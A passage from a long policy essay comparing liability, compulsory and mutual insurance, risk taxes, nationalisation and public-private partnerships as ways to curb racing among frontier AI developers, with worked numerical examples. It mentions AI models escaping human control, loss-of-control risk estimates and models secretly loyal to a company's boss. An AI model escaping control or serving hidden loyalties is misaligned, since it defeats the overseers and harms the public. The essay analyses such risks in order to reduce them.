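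The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law.

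The revised directive still exempts a producer from liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a country chooses to remove that defence. A frontier developer whose model escaped human control in a way nobody knew how to detect could therefore argue that it owed its victims no compensation.

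## Would compulsory insurance or a tax on risk do what liability cannot?

A developer can avoid paying part of a court judgment by going bankrupt, and it may not care about a judgment that arrives after it has won the race. Compulsory insurance and a tax on risk would both avoid these problems by making the developer pay before it releases a model. Insurance premiums would go to a company that compensates any victims, while the tax would go to the government and be based on the harm the developer is likely to do.

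Suppose a start-up with $2bn in assets has a 1% chance each year of doing $20bn of damage. Liability alone costs it an expected $20m a year, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law makes it buy $20bn of cover, a fair premium is $200m a year. A safety measure that cut the chance to 0.4% would save the start-up $12m a year without insurance and $120m with it.

### What an insurer can do about risk

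The start-up saves that $120m only if the insurer can see the safety measure and lowers the premium. Otherwise insurance makes matters worse, because the start-up has passed its own $2bn of risk to the insurer and no longer gains anything by being careful. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurers limit moral hazard by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them and refusing to cover those that don't meet a standard. American car insurers also fund an institute that rates cars for safety. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute stays honest because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong, whereas a certifier hired by a developer doesn't lose money if it is wrong.

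A rich company already expects to pay for most of the harm it might do, so a fair premium mainly replaces damages it would have owed anyway. For such a company, the insurer's power to refuse cover matters more than the price. If the law requires insurance and nobody will sell it, the company can't release its model.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He sees the most scope for this in rare, large accidents whose victims aren't the company's customers. Customers can leave a developer whose chatbot keeps giving them bad advice, but someone whose hospital loses power because an AI escaped can't respond that way, because they had no contract with the developer.

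In his account, insurers do best when they specialise in one industry, cover a few large companies and have so much money at stake that they can't afford to learn from accidents. Clear and strict liability also helps. If a company can avoid paying by showing that it took care, its insurer may find it cheaper to prepare that defence than to prevent the accident.

Insurance has a mixed record of reducing risk in other industries. Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved the environmental record of oil and gas drillers, and that drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor them. But other research found that car insurance led to more deaths on the road. After data breaches, cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret. Insurers of company directors have often done little to prevent misconduct.

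Trout also tested whether AI companies could pay $20bn in damages, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and several start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, then worth about $300bn and $60bn. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments now exceed $20bn more than ten times over, so it is judgment-proof only against harms far larger than any insurer will cover.

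Trout thinks the main reasons to require insurance are the race for customers, founders' overconfidence and the lack of safety research that no company will fund because its rivals would benefit too. A single insurer covering all the main developers could pay for that research and would keep most of the benefit. He gives less weight to developers' inability to pay full damages, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in the bank. He would require cover only for catastrophes and bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

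Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would probably gain from such a law but did not fund the study.

### How American nuclear insurance works

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957 to get reactors built. Operators bought $60m of private insurance, the government promised up to $500m more, and the law capped liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry.

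The present system has two layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers offer, which has been $500m per site since 2024. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country must contribute, whoever caused it. Each owes up to about $158m per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, but pays no more than about $25m per reactor a year. With 95 reactors contributing, the two layers come to about $16.3bn.

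Nobody in the industry owes anything beyond that. Congress has promised to do whatever is necessary to compensate victims if the money runs out, but it has set no money aside for this and could charge either the industry or taxpayers. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The insurance also pays if a supplier was at fault. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

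No American accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71m. An accident as costly as Fukushima would have exhausted the pool several times over, since Japan's government puts the total cost of that disaster, including the clean-up, at more than ¥20tn, or well over $100bn.

Nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents, so they should have a strong reason to monitor one another. Trout notes that they did little monitoring between 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident. This counts against Friedman's proposal to make AI developers share liability, because the nuclear operators had a similar arrangement and it took an accident to make them cooperate.

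After the accident they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect member companies' plants. They also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover their own losses. It accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. When one company's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute passed the warnings on to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to both executives' dismissal.

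The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, recommends similar peer review for AI. But it adds that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher rules from the government, and that the government may no longer be able to make that threat credible. The nuclear regulator could take away an operator's licence, but no federal agency has that power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

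### Is a cap on liability a subsidy?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a version of the nuclear system for AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else could be sued, not even the business using the model. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap what it owed.

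Making one party liable keeps premiums down, because insurers don't have to cover several defendants for the same accident. With a cap, insurers know the most they could lose. Trout also argues that a cap much above $200bn would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly might see that as an advantage.

Suppose an AI accident did $1tn of damage and the developers had a pool as large as the nuclear industry's. The pool would pay $16.3bn, or 1.6% of the damage. Victims would bear the other $983.7bn unless Congress decided to compensate them with taxpayers' money, and Congress would have little reason to compensate foreigners.

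Whether the cap is a subsidy depends on what the company could have paid without it. A start-up worth $5bn could not have paid $1tn, so a pool of $16.3bn leaves victims better off. A company worth $1.5tn could lose the whole $1tn. If a $1tn accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the company's shareholders should expect to lose $1bn a year without a cap and at most $16.3m with one. The difference of nearly $984m a year is a subsidy from potential victims and taxpayers, and it makes racing more attractive.

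Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what developers could pay. That was much easier when Anthropic was worth $60bn. At its listing price, the cap would have to exceed $1.5tn, and $20bn of insurance would cover little more than 1% of it.

AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. If six developers each contributed as much as the owner of one reactor, the pool would hold only about $1.5bn. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise about $2.6bn.

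*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a federal backstop for the worst losses, above compulsory private insurance and an industry fund for smaller, recurring ones. If the government provided this cover for free, it would be another subsidy. Trout has suggested that the government charge risk-based premiums for uninsurable disasters, and acknowledges that these would in effect be a tax.

### An insurer that the developers own

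In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong.

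Trout, Dattani and Kvist give a much older precedent in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire-insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city was full of closely packed wooden houses. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

Suppose a mutual insurer has five equal members, and one carelessly causes a $20bn accident. Each member pays $4bn, which gives the four careful members a reason to stop the careless one beforehand. But the careless member also pays only $4bn, whereas alone it might have paid the full $20bn. Unless the mutual raises that member's premium or threatens to expel it, the arrangement will encourage the carelessness it is meant to prevent.

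In the earlier example of five founders, only the most optimistic would go ahead. If the law required insurance and the mutual decided by majority vote which models to cover, the other four could stop him by refusing to cover his model.

They could also refuse because they wanted his customers, or all five could agree on standards that cost them little. A regulator would have to watch for both. Members would also have to show one another how their systems failed, despite the trade secrets that obstruct Friedman's scheme. Rivals can sometimes manage this. Many of the largest American law firms, for example, insure one another through mutuals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But a law firm's mistake usually harms only a few clients.

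Membership would probably have to be compulsory, because the most reckless developer would have the most reason to stay out. Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, co-founded the start-up that employs Trout, so the proposal's sponsors have a commercial interest in it.

### Why insurers are reluctant

Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against AI models' errors only up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says such cover "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth".

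Many insurers are trying to reduce their coverage of AI. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to *The coverage gap*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objects that exclusions will cause more disputes, and says it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

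According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers can't charge more for a risk they haven't noticed, so silent cover gives nobody a reason to be safer.

Insurers usually rely on accidents being unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells $10m of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of claiming in any year. It should expect to pay $100m a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $250m in a year. If all the businesses use the same AI model and only a fault in that model would cause a claim, the insurer pays nothing 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs forty times as much money in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company,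 but they worry about a fault that affects thousands at once.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so insurers have no useful claims data. A fair premium for a $20bn accident is $200m if the chance of it is 1%, but $2m if the chance is 0.01%. Nuclear insurers dealt with the lack of data by having engineers model how a reactor could fail. Trout finds that insurers can price dangers they have identified but struggle with those nobody has thought of, which may include the worst ones from AI.

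Governments can help insurers practise estimating their losses from a disaster. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them, as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains. The same exercise for an AI disaster would at least reveal silent cover.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes selling the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects their other investments. An AI catastrophe might ruin those other investments too, so they would probably want much more interest.

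### Taxing the risk

The factory owner in the first section refused to buy a $100,000 filter because most of the $500,000 of damage from his smoke fell on other people. Suppose their share was $490,000. If the government charged him that much a year for the smoke, he would buy the filter. This charge is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, and it equals the harm that a choice does to others.

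Such a tax could cover much larger risks than insurance, because nobody has to hold enough money to pay for the disaster. A developer whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing the $10tn epidemic would owe $10bn. Anthropic could afford that, and safety work that halved the risk would save it $5bn. Under liability, its shareholders' expected loss from the same risk would be only $1.5bn.

A tax could apply when a developer scales up a model or when it releases one. Catastrophic risk is unpriced in both decisions, according to Faivre and Cen's 2026 survey of AI taxation. The government could easily tax the computing power used in training, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one. A tax on the risk itself would reward care, but somebody would have to estimate that risk.

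### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine what happens when the two sides' estimates differ. In their model, a developer can release an AI product to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the product is, and the developer can withdraw it afterwards.

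Imagine a society of 99 households and one developer, in which each licence is worth $100 to its buyer and the developer charges the full $100. Every licence in use also does some harm to all 100 parties. The developer counts only the harm to itself:

| Expected harm to each party | Total harm per licence | Best for society | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | Release to everyone | Releases to everyone |
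| $5 | $500 | Test first | Releases to everyone |
| $150 | $15,000 | Test on a small group | Tests on a larger group |

In the middle row, the developer skips a test that society needs. In the last row, it tests, but on too many people, because each extra licence costs the developer $50 and society $14,900.

If everyone agreed about the danger, a tax on the harm that actually occurred would solve both problems. Suppose instead that the regulator expects $5 of harm to each party and the developer expects $0.50. The regulator thinks the developer will owe $495 per licence, but the developer expects to owe $49.50, so it releases the product to everyone. A developer that expected no harm would ignore the tax.

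Charging the developer $495 in advance would stop that release, but an optimistic developer would still test on too many people, because it expects the test to go well and large profits to follow. The regulator could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed. But developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are, because in the model that would lower their tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the product immediately or must test it, and limits the size of the test group. After the test, the regulator approves the product or orders its withdrawal. British financial regulators have run similar trials of new products since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have copied them.

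This works well for harms that grow with the number of users and stop when the developer withdraws the product. It is much less useful for an AI that might escape during the test, since keeping the group of testers small wouldn't limit the damage. The model also has only one developer, so the developer can't lose customers to a rival by waiting.

The case for an advance tax also assumes that the developer is more optimistic than the government. But in the United States in 2026, Amodei was more worried about catastrophe than the president was. A government that thought the danger was close to zero would set an advance tax close to zero and approve nearly everything. A tax on actual harm would then work better, because its effect depends on how much danger the developer itself sees, although the developer's ability to pay would again limit it.

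Even a worried government might set the tax too low. If it counted only the American share of a $10tn epidemic that spread evenly around the world, it would charge the developer $0.4bn for a 0.1% risk, instead of $10bn. It might charge even less if it feared the tax would help China win the AI race.

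## Would nationalisation bring the two sets of incentives together?

A tax still leaves the developer to decide whether to go ahead. Under nationalisation, the state takes ownership or direct control of frontier AI development and makes that decision itself. It no longer has to guess what a chief executive believes about the danger, and it could afford to compensate far more victims than any company could. But a government that would set a tax too low because it feared China would have the same fear when deciding whether a company it owned should go ahead.

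### Buying the companies, taking their chips or competing with them

A government could buy the developers or seize them. Either would be expensive in the United States, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property that the government takes. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5tn at its listing, and a new owner would also take on its $895.4bn of commitments. Google's AI developer is part of Alphabet, so the government would have to split the company up or buy its search business too. A president probably couldn't do this alone. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

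A government might find it cheaper to take over the computing power and leave the companies with their shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which allows the US president to require companies to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of scarce supplies. If a government project claimed nearly all the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that the Act's wording seems to allow this, but that the feasibility of doing so is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

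The mildest form of nationalisation is a public developer that competes with private ones. It takes nothing from existing companies and affects their behaviour only if they expect it to be a serious competitor.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and counts equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation. A minority stake alone would still let the company set its own pace.

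### What happens to the race

The profit from beating a domestic rival would disappear if one owner owned both companies. In the earlier example of two developers planning a June release, one had reason to skip a month of tests because it could take $5bn of profit from the other. A government that owned both would gain nothing by moving contracts between them, so it would do the tests.

A government that nationalised its AI developers could also set one pace for all of them. In the main example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing each laboratory puts into research, they take 69 months. But a law could impose the same rule on private companies, and neither a US law nor a US takeover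 would bind a Chinese developer.

The decision-maker would also count more of the losses. In the earlier examples, the firm races because it counts fewer of them, while the state weighs a gain of $5tn against an expected loss of $19.6tn and holds back if it has no rival to fear.

Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Nationalisation can end only the race among companies, and it may speed up the one between superpowers.

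Suppose again that a rival's victory would do this state $60tn of harm. It then races if the chance of that victory, should it hold back, is above about 24%. A takeover could move that chance in either direction:

| Effect of the takeover | Chance that the rival wins if the state holds back | Expected benefit of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling the companies' chips lengthens the state's lead | Falls from 30% to 20% | Falls from $23tn to $17tn | The state stops racing |
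| The rival starts a national project of its own | Rises from 20% to 30% | Rises from $17tn to $23tn | The state starts racing |

The expected loss from racing is $19.6tn in every row. In the bottom row, the government had good reason to hold its private companies back by law, and nationalising them started a race the government would otherwise have prevented.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss both effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think China would probably respond by speeding up, and might try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that nationalised AI to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. But they admit that China may lack the computing power to keep up, in which case pooling American chips would reduce the pressure to race. *Against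 racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race, so people who ignore this response overestimate the benefit of racing.

Game theory doesn't settle whether two large competitors are safer than a dozen small ones. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms spend less of their resources on speed when there are fewer of them. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of those colleagues, extra players make everyone less reckless. The danger there arises as soon as there are two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If the earlier model is the better guide, merging all the American developers while a Chinese one remained would leave two competitors, the most dangerous number.

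A state can also race harder than its companies did, because it can raise money through taxes, while a private developer can spend only what its customers, lenders and investors will provide. The state might also face political pressure to hurry. A president who had just paid $1.5tn for Anthropic might struggle to justify leaving its computers idle.

Nationalisation would do nothing for people in other countries. If the $10tn epidemic spread evenly around the world, the American government would still count only about 4% of the deaths. A company with foreign shareholders has at least a financial reason to care what happens to some foreigners. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes building on this incentive by keeping AGI in companies with shareholders in many countries and reducing the risk that a government expropriates them.

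### When a public developer slows private ones down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider "cautious public entry", in which a government sets up its own developer, and find that it can make society better off in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), such a project would prioritise safety over speed, which could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

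It may seem odd that another competitor would make private firms more careful. One reason is that losing to a careful rival is less frightening than losing to a careless one. The earlier example of a firm that races at an expected loss shows how this could work. The firm would gain $0.5tn from building a safe AGI and lose $1tn in a catastrophe, and the risk is 40% whichever private firm wins. Now add a public project whose AGI would carry a risk of only 5%:

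| Who builds AGI first | The firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The firm itself | −$0.1tn |
| A private rival | −$0.4tn |
| The public project | −$0.05tn |

The firm wants to beat a private rival, but it would rather lose to the public project than win. It therefore has a selfish reason to slow down if the public project is its main competitor.

This depends on private AGI being very dangerous. If the private risk were 10% instead of 40%, the firm would expect to gain $0.35tn by winning and lose $0.05tn if the public project won. It would still strongly want to win, and the public project would barely affect its behaviour.

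The public project also needs a realistic chance of winning. With a one-in-ten chance, it would lower the total risk from 40% to 36.5% if the private firms carried on as before. But in this kind of model, an extra competitor pushes firms towards speed. If the private firms cut their safety work until their own risk reached 45%, the total would rise to 41%, higher than without the public project. With a one-in-two chance, the project would reduce the total risk to 25% even if the private firms reacted the same way.

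The government has to build AI quickly enough to worry Anthropic and OpenAI, but carefully enough that it would be safe for the government to win. It might manage both if it had much more computing power than they did, though taking that power from the companies would make this less like competition and more like a takeover.

The project would also have to stay cautious when it is losing. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster will be tempted to drop its safety rules as soon as it falls behind, and private firms that expect this have no reason to slow down. A public developer supervised by Clayton, who thinks it risky not to be first, might just add another competitor to the race.

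A country with less interest in military supremacy could make a more believable promise. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar model of public development. But the Swiss are unlikely to build AGI before American companies do, so the companies have little reason to wait for them.

### The argument for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, perhaps combined with the discovery that China had infiltrated American laboratories, to convince Washington that the technology was too dangerous to leave to start-ups. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions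 of dollars. He thought the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin, so the government wouldn't necessarily own anything.

The events of 2026 fit the beginning of his story better than the end. The attack on Hugging Face frightened many people, but Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, which fall far short of a merger. Some forecasts of this kind also influence what they predict. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If Chinese officials believe such a project is coming, they have a reason to start their own first.

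Aschenbrenner argues that a single project is necessary as well as likely, and his best argument is about theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. If China could steal each American model, the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work, and every American precaution would be wasted. He doubts that a private company could resist the full effort of Chinese intelligence without the government's help.

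Forethought accepts that one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more tempting target. And the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them. Aschenbrenner also worries that competing companies couldn't agree to slow down, but a regulator could solve that too. He replies that regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week. He may be right, although he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent either.

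Competition between companies has some safety benefits too. Companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. A single project would lose these benefits, and its own teams might still race each other. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would concentrate, but they stress how uncertain they are. Their conclusion also assumes that the risk of AI escaping human control is below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might accept more political danger to reduce it.

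Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, put that risk much higher and still oppose a national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high whether the US government races or leaves companies alone. A national project would reduce the risk of criminals and terrorists misusing AI from high to low, because fewer people could get dangerous models. But it would raise the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime from medium to high. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and both work for an institute that wants an international halt. The ratings show that keeping a model from terrorists and stopping a government from racing are separate problems.

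### Companies, socialists and free-marketeers

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has claimed that liability will drive AI companies to ask for nationalisation. A company would like somebody else to pay its damages. If Anthropic faced a 5% chance each year of a judgment that wiped it out, its shareholders would expect to lose about $75bn a year and might gladly sell it to the government for $1.5tn.

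Before accepting nationalisation, companies can ask governments to limit their liability. When nobody would insure nuclear reactors in the 1950s, the industry got a cap on its liability and kept its profits. OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would excuse merely careless developers from paying for the largest disasters. Nationalisation seems more likely after a disaster, when a ruined company has nothing left to protect. The US government took a 79.9% stake in the insurer AIG in roughly those circumstances in 2008. Such a rescue would come too late to prevent the harm, and if companies expected one, they would have less reason to be careful.

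On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders also wants public ownership, with the government holding half of each large AI company, according to the R Street Institute. Taxpayers, who would have to pay for much of a disaster, would then receive more of the profits too. Public ownership would do less to change how much the country as a whole stands to gain from racing, because most of the money would move from American shareholders to American taxpayers. But politicians would have more to spend while the race continued, and might come to rely on that money.

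Thierer objects to government control regardless of who proposes it. He argues that in a market, many companies can try different ideas and learn which ones work, whereas a state owner would have to decide in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He also warns about free speech, a serious concern if the government controlled the systems people use to look things up and write. He would deal with AI's dangers through broad taxes or general regulations.

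The argument that nationalisation would slow innovation is weaker against people who want AI to slow down. If officials halved the pace of AI progress, they would achieve what Amodei has been asking for. But racing would become more attractive if they slowed safety research just as much, or if a rival kept going at full speed.

Losing researchers could cause both problems. Aschenbrenner expects a secure project to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many of the people building frontier models in the United States were born abroad, some in China, and might not pass the vetting. Others could earn far more elsewhere. The most worried researchers might refuse to work on what they saw as a weapon, which would leave the optimists to judge whether it was safe.

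### A state that supervises itself

When a private company runs a dangerous project, the government can inspect it, fine it or shut it down. If the government runs the project, it is also the inspector. From the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

A government AGI project would raise the stakes because whoever controlled it might be able to keep power permanently. Forethought points out that when several companies compete, each has to sell access to good models or lose customers, so the rest of society has powerful AI too. Each company also employs experts who might notice if a rival's model were secretly loyal to the rival's boss. A single government project would have no competitors to force it to share access and few outsiders able to check it, and the president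 would be much closer to controlling it.

Aschenbrenner fears the same thing from private chief executives, who might use superintelligence to overthrow the government. In Situational Awareness he argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept armies under control for centuries, whereas an AI laboratory's special governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He has a point about the laboratories, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within a week. But refusing illegal orders works because a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need far fewer, so the safeguard Aschenbrenner relies on could fail once a government had such systems.

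The prospect of lasting power also gives a leader a personal reason to race. If he expects victory to keep him in office, he stands to gain a great deal beyond the national benefit, and his citizens share the risk without sharing that gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If the project were classified, voters might never learn that their government had accepted such a risk. Foreign governments couldn't see how fast the project was moving and would have to assume the worst.

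Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. Staff would report dangerous AI abilities at regular intervals and whenever they appeared. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block training of a new model. The project would also track foreign progress, audit its own risks, limit how far AI could automate the research, and develop ways to check that other countries were keeping to an agreement.

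The board matters most, because it could refuse when the president wanted to race. It would need to be independent, since a president who could dismiss its members could get the answer he wanted. Safety staff without power over the pace of development would achieve less. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising the share of computing that every racing laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

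### Suing the government

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees, much as they could from a private employer. But Congress kept several exceptions, and the most important for a national AI project bars claims over decisions that involve a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.

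The Supreme Court first applied the exception to a disaster in 1953. Six years earlier, fertiliser made under a government export programme had exploded on a ship in Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The victims' families argued that officials had been careless about how the fertiliser was made, packed and labelled. In *Dalehite v. United States*, the Court ruled that these choices were part of a plan that officials had the discretion to make, so the government owed nothing. Two years later, Congress voted to compensate the victims.

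People who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada had a similar experience. A trial judge found in 1984 that the government had negligently failed to warn them about fallout, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because decisions about warnings were discretionary. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $50,000 each to those with certain cancers, nearly three decades after the last atmospheric test there.

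Courts now first ask whether the official had a choice. If a law or regulation required a specific action and the official didn't take it, the exception doesn't apply. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine proceed with a claim that regulators had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves weighing public policy considerations, such as safety against cost or national security.

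Suppose a nationalised developer releases a model after a week of tests instead of a month, because its director fears losing ground to China, and the model causes an epidemic. A court would probably dismiss the victims' claims because the director had weighed safety against national security. If a private company such as Anthropic had made the same choice, the victims could at least have tried to prove negligence.

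Congress could prevent this by writing precise duties into law. If a statute prohibited releasing a model before it passed a particular month-long test, the director would have no discretion to skip the test. Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules would have the same effect if Congress made them binding and specific, but not if they told officials to use their judgment. Precise rules are hard to write for a technology that changes every few months, and a Congress anxious about China might not want to write them.

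Even then, the Act doesn't allow strict liability or punitive damages, so neither of the main tools Weil proposes for private developers would work against the government. A company that built the model under contract might share some of the government's protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors that follow reasonably precise government specifications and disclose known dangers.

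The Act also excludes claims for injuries suffered in foreign countries, even when the careless decision was made in the United States. After an epidemic that spread evenly around the world, the families of about 96% of the dead could claim nothing under the Act.

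## Would public–private partnership or public shareholding do so?

A government can take part in AI development without owning it. It could run a project jointly with companies and other governments, or take shares in the companies and leave them in charge. Rival developers could also agree to share their profits. People often discuss these arrangements together because they would all spread the benefits of AI more widely. But they have very different effects on the incentive to race.

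### Sharing control with allies

A public–private partnership is a project in which companies and one or more governments share control, funding and returns. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a detailed plan for one led by the United States. The other members would be democratic allies, such as the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, ASML, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic.

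The members would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building one large computing cluster and training a frontier model on it under strict safety tests. If that worked, they would repeat this on a larger scale every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, so companies would have to join to stay at the frontier. The cluster would be in the United States, with American security agencies guarding it.

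Belfield compares this project with private and national ones. In his judgment, it ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and Lockheed Martin. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending, but delays might be acceptable to someone who wants AI to slow down.

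The partnership would reduce the profit from beating a domestic rival only once the other frontier projects had joined. Until then, it would be one more competitor. The companies would still want quick returns, since Belfield expects them to take part willingly only if they can profit. A company inside the project could press for an early release but couldn't order one alone.

For states, the partnership widens the group of people whose losses might count. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and all the proposed members together have about 14%. Suppose the $10tn epidemic would spread evenly around the world, and a safety measure would cut its chance by one percentage point. The measure is worth $4bn to the United States, $14bn to the members together and $100bn to the world. If it cost $10bn, it would be worth buying for the members together but not for the United States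 alone.

But Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult the other members, because voting could cause gridlock or leave Washington outvoted. An ally would influence decisions mainly by threatening to leave. That threat would be fairly serious from the Netherlands, which could withhold ASML's machines, but less so from Taiwan, which relies on American military protection.

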